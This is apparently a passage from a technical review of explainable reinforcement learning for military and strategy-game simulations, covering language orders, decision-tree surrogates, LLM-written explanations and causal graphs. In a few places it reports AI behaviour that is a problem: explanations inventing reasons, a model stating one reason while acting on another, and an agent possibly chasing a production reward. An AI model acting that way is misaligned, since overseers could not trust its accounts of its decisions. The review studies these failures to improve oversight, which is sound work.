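Messages go only from the learned commander to the companies, which run on scripts, though the researchers planned to train them later. A ReLeGs sentence is part of the decision because the company acts on it, unlike a description that a language model writes about a policy afterwards. The sentence is therefore a faithful record of the order, but it doesn't give the reason for attacking on the left, which stays inside the commander's network.

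The commander learned from the outcomes of gradually harder battles. Learning to write valid sentences was a separate problem, since eight words from a vocabulary of 125 can form about 60 quadrillion strings, most of them nonsense. The researchers first trained a network to compress and reproduce sentences from a rule-based generator. They then trained the half that writes sentences on both compressed sentences, which it had to reproduce, and random numbers, which it had to turn into any grammatical sentence. Each mistake lowered the score by 0.1, and the network reached 0.9 out of 1, or about one mistake per sentence.

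A network trained this way can produce a grammatical order from noise, so good grammar is not evidence that an order fits the battle. The fully trained sentence writer produced correct sentences but could not adapt them as the battle required, so the researchers moved the second stage into the battle training.

Möbius and colleagues mainly measured learning speed. The commander that used sentences needed about 38 per cent as many training samples to reach a similar result as an earlier version, which chose among 58,000 movement orders. The wording may not explain the improvement, because the new orders also left more of the work to the companies' scripts, and the researchers acknowledge that the two versions are not fully comparable. They say that the sentences make the commander's decisions easier to understand, but they report no test in which officers read them.

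In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) cut the commander's vocabulary to 22 items because unused words had slowed training. Ten of the items are digits, and the only verbs are "attack", "move" and "observe". The 2022 commander could tell a company to hide in a forest, which at least hinted at a purpose, but the 2023 commander can only tell it to move to a pair of coordinates.

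The 2023 version also lets the operator give the commander a priority in words, such as attacking as fast as possible or losing as few units as possible. The same policy moved its companies differently under these two priorities. This is better evidence of why the commander acts as it does than the wording of any order, because the researchers changed one input and the behaviour changed with it. An operator could test a single order the same way, by changing the priority and checking whether the commander still issues that order.

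### When the receiver corrects the message

The 2022 ReLeGs paper mentions that a receiver can correct flaws in a sender's messages and still act correctly. Eloff and Engelbrecht (2021) found this in a maze experiment, reported in *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language*. ReLeGs itself had no learned receiver to correct messages.

In the experiment, a sender sees an 8-by-8 maze and writes instructions of up to four words from a vocabulary of 31. A receiver, which can't see the maze, turns each instruction into steps. Eloff and Engelbrecht first trained each agent with a hand-coded partner. When they then paired the two agents, the pair completed between 68 and 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the maze. Random movement completed 55 to 77 per cent, and in one maze it beat the pair. After the receiver trained on the sender's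 own messages, the pair completed all six mazes every time.

The receiver never saw the maze, so it can't have noticed the sender's mistakes. It probably learned where this sender's phrases usually led, which would have been easier with only six mazes and a fixed goal. In one published sample, the sender tells the receiver to move down one block, but the receiver moves down and then left, and reaches the goal. The message may well have caused both moves, but its English meaning explains only the first.

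Eloff and Engelbrecht report that the messages scored 0.85 for similarity to a set of reference instructions, compared with 0.24 for random words. This score measures whether the messages look like English instructions, so a receiver could ignore their ordinary meaning without lowering it. A better test would compare the receiver's moves with those of the hand-coded partner, which already translated sentences into moves. This would show how often the receiver followed the literal meaning of the messages.

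Scripted companies can't drift in this way, because in the 2023 version of ReLeGs a parser passes each order to a fixed set of rules. But the commander can still drift in how it uses words, because it learns what each order achieves in the simulation, which may differ from what an officer would mean by it. For example, if the script for "observe" happened to keep companies out of enemy fire, the commander might learn to order "observe" to protect a damaged company. An officer would take the same order as an attempt to gather information.

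### From orders to plans

*Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned lower-level units had difficulty balancing orders against their own tactical situation. Explaining a unit's action by its order would therefore be unreliable, because the unit might have done the same thing in response to its own situation. The researchers also stopped using sentences as orders, because the huge number of possible strings slowed learning and invalid ones were so common that the system needed complicated fallbacks.

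The current agent chooses a company, then an action, then details such as a destination. A person draws an operational plan on a map, and the software blocks every action that departs from the plan. The researchers first tried rewarding the agent for following the plan, but this failed, and the reward code grew to more than 200 lines.

If a company stays on its route under fire, the operator can check whether the plan had led the software to block any order to leave it. The block doesn't explain how the agent chose among the remaining actions. It may not even explain why the company stayed, since the agent might have kept it on the route anyway. Lifting the block at that moment and running the agent again would show whether the block had changed the order.

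## Decision trees that imitate a policy

Scripted units have readable rules because a programmer wrote them. When an agent has no hand-written rules, software can search its recorded behaviour for rules that would reproduce that behaviour. The result is often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the target within 30 km?" Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which holds a decision.

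### Learning from air defence crews

The Dutch research organisation TNO fitted trees to people's decisions. *Data-Driven Behavior Modeling of an Army Ground-Based Air Defense System (AGBADS)* (Burger, Schadd and de Reus, 2022) used records from Joint Project Optic Windmill 2021, a European missile defence exercise. Real crews used NASAMS, a ground-based launcher system, to fire simulated missiles at simulated aircraft.

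The data contained 543 firings, which the researchers grouped into 317 salvos. For each salvo, they took the situations recorded up to ten minutes before the first shot, which gave 5,537 data points. They fitted separate models for how long a crew waits before firing, how many missiles it fires and which launcher it uses. The inputs included the target's distance, altitude, speed and group size.

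They compared single trees with random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many trees and that they consider too complex to explain. The simple guess in the table is the average for the first two decisions and the nearest launcher for the third.

| Decision | Simple guess | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until firing, average error | 120 s | 70 s | 46 s | 30 s |
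| Missiles in the salvo, average error | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Launcher, share correct | 35% | 46% | 54% | 53% |

A readable tree predicts salvo size with almost no loss of accuracy, but its timing error is more than twice that of XGBoost, and it picks the wrong launcher more than half the time.

The exercise data are classified, so Burger and colleagues publish neither the real trees nor their sizes. The one tree they print is fictional and has three levels of questions, all about distance, to predict how many seconds will pass before the crew fires. They report that distance mattered most for timing, and that group size, followed by altitude, mattered most for the number of missiles. Experts helped choose the inputs, but the paper describes no test in which operators read a tree. The researchers were building a review tool for the 2023 exercise.

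Operators likely already know that distance matters, and the finding partly follows from arithmetic. Suppose every crew fires when a target reaches 25 km. A target approaching at 250 metres per second will be fired on in 60 seconds if it is 40 km away, and in 20 seconds if it is 30 km away. A tree that predicts this time would need several leaves to express the single rule. Predicting the range at which crews fire would have shown the rule directly.

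Burger and colleagues suggest that trainees could learn from the tree that they fire much too early. But the tree's predictions are off by 70 seconds on average, so a shot one minute early is within its average error. The tree also imitates what crews did, so it is a standard for trainees only if those crews did the right thing, as the researchers acknowledge.

The data set also limits what the trees can explain. Every situation in it led to a shot, so the trees can't explain why a crew held its fire. Shots at the same group up to 1,000 seconds apart count as one salvo, so a crew that fires again after seeing its first missile miss looks the same as one that fires two missiles together. An instructor would want to discuss those as different tactics. The crews also worked from radar estimates and may have considered the weather or a commander's strategy, neither of which was in the data.

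### The tree as policy and the tree as copy

If one of these trees controlled a simulated air defence battery, the tree would be the policy. The questions on its path to "fire in 20 seconds" would be an intrinsic explanation, because they would have produced the order. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents a method for training trees to act as policies. The method improves the tree directly by reinforcement learning, so there is no neural network for the tree to misrepresent. It performs competitively with methods that train a tree to copy a neural network.

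A tree that describes the decisions of crews or a network is a surrogate for them. Burger and colleagues recommend the readable trees for after-action review and the more accurate models for simulating a battery. Each choice is sensible, but an exercise that used both could mislead a pilot. If the XGBoost battery shot the pilot down, the explanation might come from the tree, which was fitted to the same crews' decisions but not to XGBoost's.

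### Fitting a tree to a network

The simplest way to copy a network is to run it in the simulator, record each situation with the order the network gives, and fit a tree to the recordings. A standard algorithm tries many questions about the situation and keeps the one that best separates the orders. It repeats this within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.

The recordings cover only situations that the network reached, so a tree that turns slightly too late in a dogfight may enter a position for which it has no examples and make a worse mistake there. An older method called DAgger addresses this by letting the tree take control and recording what the network would have ordered in each situation the tree reaches. It then adds these examples to the data, fits a new tree and repeats the process.

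Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a measure of how much each situation matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy (the network in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the situations it reaches.
2. Label each situation with the network's order and add it to the data.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, in which situations with more at stake appear more often.
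4. Fit a tree to the sample and return to step 1.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 is

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) for any action a,

where V(s) is the return the network expects if it follows its own policy. For the Blue fighter with Q-values of 2.32, 2.00 and 0.00, the weight is 2.32. If its worst option were only 0.1 points below its choice, the weight would be 0.1, and the situation would appear about a twenty-third as often.

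In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves) for a perfect score, whereas plain DAgger's needed 7,967. VIPER produces small trees that play well, but it gives little weight to orders with little at stake, and an operator may also ask about those. The weight can also overstate how much a choice matters, because it depends on the worst action. Blue's choice between accelerating and firing gets the full 2.32 even though only 0.32 points separate the two.

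A tree can also have faults that the network it imitates lacks. In a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail there. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a question at the top, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. This is a strong result if the tree will play the game, but the proof does not cover the network, and the researchers say they cannot know whether the network has failures of its own.

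Later methods have had different aims. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) fits trees to earn reward rather than to match the network's actions, which is the right aim if the tree will replace the network. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) object that explanations from extracted policies are often inconsistent with how the agent behaves, so they build agreement with the agent into the extraction, which is the better aim for explaining an agent.

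### What an agreement score hides

The usual measure of a surrogate is its **fidelity**, the share of visited situations in which it gives the same order as the policy:

fidelity = situations with the same order ÷ all situations visited

If a tree has a fidelity of 95 per cent and its errors are independent, the chance that it agrees with the policy on 40 decisions in a row is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Anyone who used the tree to retrace an engagement of that length would usually get at least one decision wrong.

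But errors probably aren't independent. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that steer simulated drones towards targets on a grid. They found that 68 per cent of the disagreements between tree and network occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. When errors cluster like this, the tree will match the network throughout more than 13 per cent of engagements, but it will match less often in crowded engagements than the overall score suggests.

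High fidelity can also be misleading when an action is rare. Suppose a fighter makes 1,000 decisions and fires in 20 of them. A tree that never fires has a fidelity of 98 per cent. Another tree fires in 18 of those 20 situations and also in 30 where the fighter does not. Its fidelity is only 96.8 per cent, but it is the only one of the two that could help explain a shot. Reporting agreement separately for each action would reveal this problem, as would a comparison with a simple guess of the kind that Burger and colleagues provide.

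Bastani and colleagues prove with an example that a policy can match the best policy at almost every step and still earn nothing, because it misses the one turn that leads to the reward. In the same example, another policy earns nearly the maximum even though it disagrees with the best policy at almost every step.

A fidelity score is also hard to turn into a guarantee. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the networks in 97.9 per cent of situations, and a model built from the trees gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision in a 200-step run. In the worst case, the 2.1 per cent disagreement adds to the network's collision risk at every step. The upper limit on that risk is then 0.3 + 200 × 2.1, or about 420 per cent, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. The researchers therefore ran the networks directly for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2 per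 cent of episodes, close to the prediction, and the drones captured every target in 48.2 per cent, compared with a predicted 43.8 per cent.

### Bigger trees agree more

Farooq and Iqbal also varied the size of their trees. Fidelity was 91.2 per cent with at most 10 questions on any path, 95.4 per cent with 12, and 97.9 per cent with 15. At a limit of 15, each tree contained about 1,800 questions. Raising the limit to 20 added only 0.4 points of fidelity and increased the number of questions per tree to about 4,200.

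A tree with 1,800 questions is too large for anyone to understand as a global explanation. Reaching a single decision takes at most 15 of them, though, so the tree can still give a readable local explanation. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting pieces of 8 to 15 nodes around the paths that lead to likely collisions.

The choice of questions in a tree matters more than their number. With the drones' raw observations, a tree of the same depth had a fidelity of 78.2 per cent. Using 50 quantities that the researchers designed raised this to 97.9 per cent. The most common of these in the finished trees was the distance to the nearest target, but the drones could detect targets only within two squares. When the nearest target was farther away, the tree may be explaining a turn by a distance that was not available to the network, unless another drone's message had included it. High fidelity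 doesn't rule this out, because a tree can match a network's decisions while using different information.

A tree's score in the game is even weaker evidence of fidelity. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, then pruned them. In one spacecraft-landing task, the tree averaged 233 points and its network 149, so the tree must have been flying differently. The researchers suspect that the network had overfitted to its training and that simplifying it helped.

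Ringer and Tokic's pruning method removes the least-visited branches first, then runs the smaller tree and restores any branch whose loss lowers the score too much. They found that some rarely visited branches were crucial. In a combat simulation, the branch that fires a missile could easily be one of these. Smaller trees also sometimes scored higher than larger ones. In another version of the landing task, the average score was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32. They measure readability by counting leaves and defer tests with people to future work.

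Fine-grained control makes trees much larger. The tree VIPER produced for continuous control of a simulated running robot's joints had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. A tree for an agent that controls a fighter's rudder and throttle would probably be just as unreadable.

### Behaviour trees

Game programmers and roboticists often use behaviour trees, which differ from decision trees. As *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) explains, a behaviour tree sends a regular signal, or "tick", down from its root. Each node that receives the tick reports one of three states: success, failure or running. A sequence node works through its branches in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running. A selector node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. An aircraft's selector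 might try "evade a missile", then "attack a target", then "patrol", so the order of the branches shows the aircraft's priorities.

Banerjee, at the University of Southern Mississippi, developed an algorithm in 2018 that converts a policy learned by reinforcement learning into a behaviour tree. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) proves that any decision tree has an equivalent behaviour tree that always selects the same action, so an analyst could also fit a decision tree to a network and then convert it. The behaviour tree might be easier to read or edit, but it would keep every error the decision tree made in imitating the network.

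In other systems the behaviour tree is part of the agent from the start. In simulated fights between pairs of F-16s, Dantas and colleagues replaced only the engagement node of the fighter's tree with a learned policy. Scripts still handle patrols, formation flying, collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. The active branch therefore explains faithfully why a fighter returned to base instead of attacking, but the tree can't explain why the fighter fired once the engagement node had taken over.

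*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tree to describe the task instead of the agent. The designer writes down what a good run should contain, and software matches each branch of the tree to a stretch of a recorded run and scores how well the policy carried out that part. An instructor could use this to see that a fighter approaches well but withdraws badly. However, the designer chooses the branches, and the policy may not divide the task the same way.

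### Turning a path into sentences

A path of 15 questions is still awkward to read, so researchers have had language models rewrite such paths. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a tree to the agent's recorded behaviour with DAgger. For each decision, they convert the tree's path to text with a template. The language model receives this text, along with the agent's action, a description of the task and a few worked examples, and writes the explanation.

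In the main test, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms for victims, some of whom are under rubble. One version of the engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds it, and another explores every room first. The researchers wrote these behaviours by hand so they would know the true reasons for the engineer's actions.

They paid special attention to moments when both versions would make the same move. When the engineer was exploring, GPT-4 with the tree's path identified its strategy in 18 of 20 explanations, but named its exact destination in only 7. With a log of the agent's situations and actions, or with no record of its behaviour, GPT-4 never identified the strategy, because it assumed that the engineer was heading for the rubble. An explanation of a combat agent could fail in the same way, by giving a sensible tactical reason that the agent did not have.

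An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), reports how often the explanations contained invented facts or reasoning. The rate ranged from 0 to 15 per cent with the tree's path, depending on the agent's behaviour and situation, and from 12 to 60 per cent with no record of behaviour. For an agent that moved in a fixed pattern, the rate was higher with a log (57 per cent) than with no record (30 per cent). The researchers found that GPT-4's explanations were more cautious when it had less information.

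These rates come from a model several generations old, and newer ones may invent less. But a better language model can't correct a tree that misrepresents the policy. If a tree matches a policy in 95 per cent of decisions and the language model describes its path without invention 90 per cent of the time, both succeed in only about 86 per cent of cases, assuming the errors are independent. Even then, the path may give a reason that the policy did not use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that its explanations reflect the agent's real decision process, and argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful. That may be enough for predicting a teammate's next move, but not for certifying the agent.

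In the 2025 study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move better with the path-based explanations than without any, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. They could not reliably detect invented information. Some knew that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it equally good or better, because it might have been true of some other agent. An operator's approval is therefore poor evidence that a generated explanation is correct.

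More recent work tests language models' explanations of their own decisions, without using a decision tree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these explanations generally help other models predict what the explaining model will do. But about 7 per cent of the explanations from leading models, and about 15 per cent from two small ones, misled every model that tried to use them. These figures don't apply to a language model that describes a separate combat policy, because it doesn't make that policy's decisions.

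Training can make a model's stated reasons match the correct answers more often without making them more faithful. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a language model decides whether to intervene and gives a reason. Reinforcement learning raised the share of stated reasons that matched the correct category from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. *Why2Speak* warns against taking this as evidence that the reasons became more faithful. The labels record which reason was right for the situation, and a model can learn to state that reason while acting on another.

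## Cause-and-effect graphs of a strategy game

A decision tree fitted to an agent explains one order at a time. An analyst may also want to know how one development in a battle leads to another, such as whether building a barracks earlier would have made the enemy lose more heavy units. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) try to answer such questions with graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. They compute the graphs from recordings of trained agents, and their main example is a small strategy game called MicroRTS.

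### The game and its unit counts

MicroRTS is a minimal real-time strategy game made for AI research. Two players control units on a grid, and each tries to destroy the other's. Workers gather resources and construct buildings. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce Light, Heavy and Ranged fighting units. Lights and Heavies can attack only adjacent squares, and a Heavy does twice as much damage as a Light. A Ranged unit can shoot three squares but dies after one point of damage.

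In MicroRTS, both players act at the same time, and an action takes several steps to complete. A chess player has about 35 options per move. On a 16-by-16 MicroRTS map, a player can have more than 10²², according to *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018).

An agent on such a map receives 27 yes-or-no values for each of the 256 squares, or 6,912 in total. These values describe the unit on the square, its owner, its health and its current action. The agent gives every unit its own order, such as "move one square north" (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021, *Gym-μRTS*).

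Nobody could read a graph with thousands of inputs, so Zhang and colleagues replace the inputs with 12 features that experts proposed. The features are the counts of six unit types on each side, such as the number of Blue Workers or Red Barracks. Blue is the trained agent and Red is CoacAI, which won the 2020 MicroRTS competition.

### From replays to arrows

The method has five steps:

1. Replay the agent's games and record the counts whenever one of them changes.
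2. Work out how much each count changed by the next record.
3. For every pair of counts, fit a model that predicts the change in the second (the target) from the first (the source), the remaining counts and the time elapsed in the game.
4. Use the model to estimate the effect of the source on the target with the other inputs held fixed.
5. Draw an arrow if the 95 per cent interval for the effect excludes zero.

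The model adds up many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible estimates, which supplies the interval in step 5. The effect in step 4 is

effect = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ] = f(1, x) − f(0, x).

Y is the change in the target, and X represents the other inputs, whose values in the situation are x. Y(1) and Y(0) are the values Y would take if the source were higher and lower, respectively, and f is the fitted model. The effect is the average difference that raising the source would make to the target if everything else in the model stayed the same.

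The method standardises the counts. By default, 0 is the average count and 1 is one standard deviation above it, so an effect of −0.5 from Blue Ranged on Red Heavy does not mean that each Ranged unit kills half a Heavy. The effect also has no fixed time span, because the next record may come two steps later or two hundred.

There are 132 possible arrows among the 12 counts. If no count affected any other and the intervals behaved like ordinary 95 per cent tests, about seven arrows would appear by chance, though Zhang and colleagues call their rule for drawing arrows conservative.

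The rule also misses real effects. In MicroRTS, only barracks can produce Heavies and only bases can produce Workers, so a correct graph should contain both links. Zhang and colleagues drew the same graph using three different intervals. The arrows from Red Barracks to Red Heavy and from Blue Base to Blue Worker appeared at 90 per cent but not at 95 per cent, their usual setting. The number of bases probably varies too little for the model to learn much from it. A missing arrow therefore does not necessarily mean that one count has no effect on another.

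### One what-if question

The **global graph** shows which counts affect which others across all the recorded games, but not how strongly. The **local model** applies the same fitted models to one situation and labels each arrow with the strength of the effect, which can help an analyst work out which count to change and whether to raise or lower it.

In the published example, Blue has plenty of Workers, one of which is building a Barracks, and Red is producing a Heavy. Suppose the analyst asks how more Blue Barracks would affect the number of Red Heavies. The local model has a positive arrow from Blue Barracks to Blue Ranged and a negative one from Blue Ranged to Red Heavy, so more Barracks should lead to more Blue Ranged units and fewer Red Heavies. In the game, a Ranged unit from the new Barracks later destroyed a Red Heavy.

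The same local model has negative arrows in both directions between Blue Ranged and Blue Heavy, −0.88 from Ranged to Heavy and −0.55 from Heavy to Ranged. Zhang and colleagues interpret this loop as a trade-off in what the agent chooses to produce. But both types come from barracks and cost two resources, so any player on a limited budget would face that trade-off. The loop is also one of the less certain findings, since both arrows dropped out of the global graph at 99 per cent.

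Zhang and colleagues then simulated the game with more Blue Heavies, and one of them destroyed a Red Heavy. They regard this as verifying the model's prediction, but it is weak evidence because Red might have lost a Heavy anyway. A proper test would compare many runs from the same situation, with and without an extra Blue Heavy. This is easy in MicroRTS because it comes with a model that simulates the effects of actions. An analyst could answer the question with these simulations alone, though the graph could still help them decide which of many what-if questions to simulate.

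### Common causes outside the counts

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of causal question, associated with seeing, doing and imagining. Watching replays is a form of seeing. Predicting what would happen if Blue built more Barracks is a question about doing. Working out whether Red would have kept a particular Heavy if Blue had not built a particular Ranged unit is a question about imagining, because in the actual game Blue built the unit and Red lost the Heavy. Answering questions about doing or imagining from replays alone requires assumptions.

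CausalXRL's main assumption is that the recorded features include every relevant variable. This is hard to accept when 12 counts replace 6,912 inputs. Suppose Red's Heavies approach Blue's base. The agent responds by building Ranged units, while its Workers surround and kill the Heavies. The number of Ranged units rises just before the number of Heavies falls, even if the Ranged units never fire. The Heavies' approach caused both changes, but the counts don't include positions, so the graph could show an arrow from Blue Ranged to Red Heavy, which would lead a player who trusted it to build Ranged units unnecessarily.

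*Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains that unobserved common causes like this make it impossible to estimate an effect accurately from observation alone. Zhang and colleagues account for one common cause, elapsed time, by including it. Without it, two counts that both tend to grow late in the game could appear to affect each other.

Their published algorithm also leaves out a common cause that they did record, the target's own current count. Red can't lose Heavies it doesn't have. Suppose that in half the records Red has no Heavies and Blue has no Ranged units. In the other half, Red has four Heavies and Blue has three Ranged units, and Red loses one Heavy by the next record. Unless another count also distinguished the two halves, the model would attribute the lost Heavy to the Ranged units, even if other units killed it.

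Holding all the other counts fixed causes a different problem. Blue's Barracks harm Red's Heavies mostly through the units they produce. If the model holds the number of Ranged units fixed, it removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes this error and a related one, in which adjusting for a shared result of two variables creates a false link between them. Zhang and colleagues fit a separate model for each pair of counts, but they always hold all the remaining counts fixed, whatever their role. Users have to follow chains of arrows, as in the Barracks example, because a direct arrow may omit most of the effect.

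Experiments avoid most of these problems. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds small random shifts to an agent's actions as it plays, then learns which patterns of behaviour change its total reward. Because the shifts are random, nothing in the game causes them, so a difference that reliably follows a shift is an effect of it. The paper uses this method to find biases and failures in a robot that plays table tennis. A MicroRTS version might occasionally replace an order for a Ranged unit with one for a Light unit.

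### Arrows with actions attached

Earlier causal graphs did include the agent's orders. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced **action influence models**, in which every arrow has an action attached. Its main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. In this version, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots only when the agent takes the action "build supply depot". People draw the arrows, and the software learns the strength of each one from the agent's recorded experience.

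The software can then use the model to answer questions about an order. When a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, the software follows the chain of arrows from each action and reports where the chains differ. In the published example, the agent has one supply depot and the preferred number in the model is three. The explanation is that the agent wanted more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

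That answer comes from a graph of the game, so it would give the same goal for an agent that built supply depots at random. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) partly addresses this by adding a decision tree that represents the policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) find the graph's arrows with statistical tests instead of drawing them by hand, and keep the connection to actions. They can also train the agent on the model that explains it, which ties the explanation more closely to the agent's decisions than a graph fitted afterwards would.

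One of the two reasons Zhang and colleagues give for dropping actions from the arrows is that each type of unit can do only a few things, so many arrows would be there by definition. Attacking units would always have an arrow to the enemy base while they were destroying it, and the reader would learn little more than from watching the game. This objection also applies to their own graph. As an example of what the global graph shows, they say that more Barracks lead to more Lights, which follows from the rules.

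Their other reason is more convincing. A change in a count may result from many simultaneous orders by both players, so there is no single action to attach to the arrow. But without actions, the graph cannot explain why the agent gave a unit a particular order. If the number of Blue Workers falls from eight to seven, the count does not show which Worker died, where it was going or why the agent sent it there.

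*MACIE* (2025) describes a method that could come closer to explaining the effect of a single unit's actions. It replaces one team member's actions with those of a baseline policy, such as acting at random, and uses a learned causal model to estimate how the other members and the outcome would change. The estimate can be wrong, but in MicroRTS an analyst could make the same replacement in the game itself.

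### How the agent comes into the graph

Many of the arrows reflect the game and the opponent more than the agent. What happens to Red's units depends on the rules of combat, how CoacAI plays, and what Blue does. The agent decides what Blue builds, so arrows into Blue's counts reflect its policy more directly, though they also depend on Blue's resources and losses. The graph could change against a different opponent even if the agent's network stayed the same.

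Zhang and colleagues accept part of this, describing the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that do not recover the network's internal reasoning. Their narrower description is correct, although the conference's lay summary says *CausalXRL* provides "the reasons behind specific decisions".

In the Barracks example, Zhang and colleagues present the chain from Barracks to Ranged units to Red Heavies as the agent's strategy for weakening Red. But Huang and colleagues' standard training reward gives an agent 4 points for every combat unit it produces and 10 for winning. An agent trained this way could earn more from three Ranged units than from a victory, so it might build them even if Red had no Heavies. A test like Debrief's would delete the Red Heavy from the agent's input and check whether it still orders a Ranged unit. This would help show whether the agent builds Ranged units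 to counter Heavies or to earn the production reward.

### Predicting the agent's actions

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes and tested how well their local models predicted the agents' actions. They used four environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, a two-player version of Pong, and MicroRTS-Lite.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
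|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL beat the decision tree in three of the four environments, with the largest lead in MicroRTS-Lite. But these causal models used the environments' original state features and included the action as a variable, so that arrows could point to it. The graph of unit counts has no action variable to predict, and its accuracy remains untested.

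The test also left out every situation in which the local model found no cause for the action and so could not have explained it. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many such situations there were. The predictions also drew partly on features that the global graph had not identified as causes. A high score therefore doesn't show that the arrows capture what the action depended on.

The method built the MicroRTS-Lite graph in half a second, while two standard methods based on independence tests took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds. The difference would matter little to most analysts with only 14 features. It should matter more with larger graphs, but Zhang and colleagues say that hundreds of variables would still be a challenge.

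### Eight experienced players

Zhang and colleagues also tested the graphs with eight people who had more than seven years' experience of real-time strategy games. Each answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in a game. They got all eight answers right with the local model and four of eight without it. In the condition without it, they could look back at earlier moments and see Shapley-based weights for each feature.

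This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the questions were close to what the graph displays. One asked which type of Blue unit would be affected first if Red had more Heavies, and players could answer it by finding the arrows that start at Red Heavy. The correct answers came from what happened in the game, so the graphs were at least right in these cases. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and too small for statistical comparisons.

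The players rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Global graph | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Satisfied me | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

One player wanted the global graph to show whether each effect was positive or negative. The same player found the loop between Ranged units and Heavies confusing until the experimenter explained it, so an operator working alone might misread it.

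The local model's highest rating, 4.75, was for consistency with the agents' strategies. But the players had no independent record of those strategies, so they could judge only whether the graph fitted the play they had watched. An agent that built Ranged units for the production reward could have produced the same play.

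## What people could check in after-action reviews

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Full Spectrum Command used it with scripted soldiers, and researchers at Oregon State University have since adapted it for judging learned agents. They tested it with people who knew strategy games but not machine learning. In one experiment they counted how many of the agent's faults each person found, which is a harder test of an explanation than asking people whether it satisfied them.

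### The steps of a review

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, set out seven steps for a facilitator and a reviewer:

1. The facilitator explains how the review will work and describes the situation.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the replay and describes what happened.
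5. The reviewer suggests why it happened, then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The reviewer says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer sums up what went well, what went badly and what the agent should do differently.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision. Asking for a prediction before showing the order makes sense because the order can look obvious afterward.

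The Army's after-action review includes a step for relevant doctrine and compares events with what the commander intended. The adapted version leaves out the doctrine step and compares events with what the reviewer expected. Leaving it out works for a game that has no doctrine, but a military user would have to restore it.

### Forecasts that a replay can contradict

The agent plays Tug of War, a game that the team built in StarCraft II. Two AI players each have a base in an upper lane and another in a lower lane. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 rounds, each player can buy buildings that produce troops in one of the lanes, or invest in more income. The troops march and fight without orders. Each of the three troop types beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

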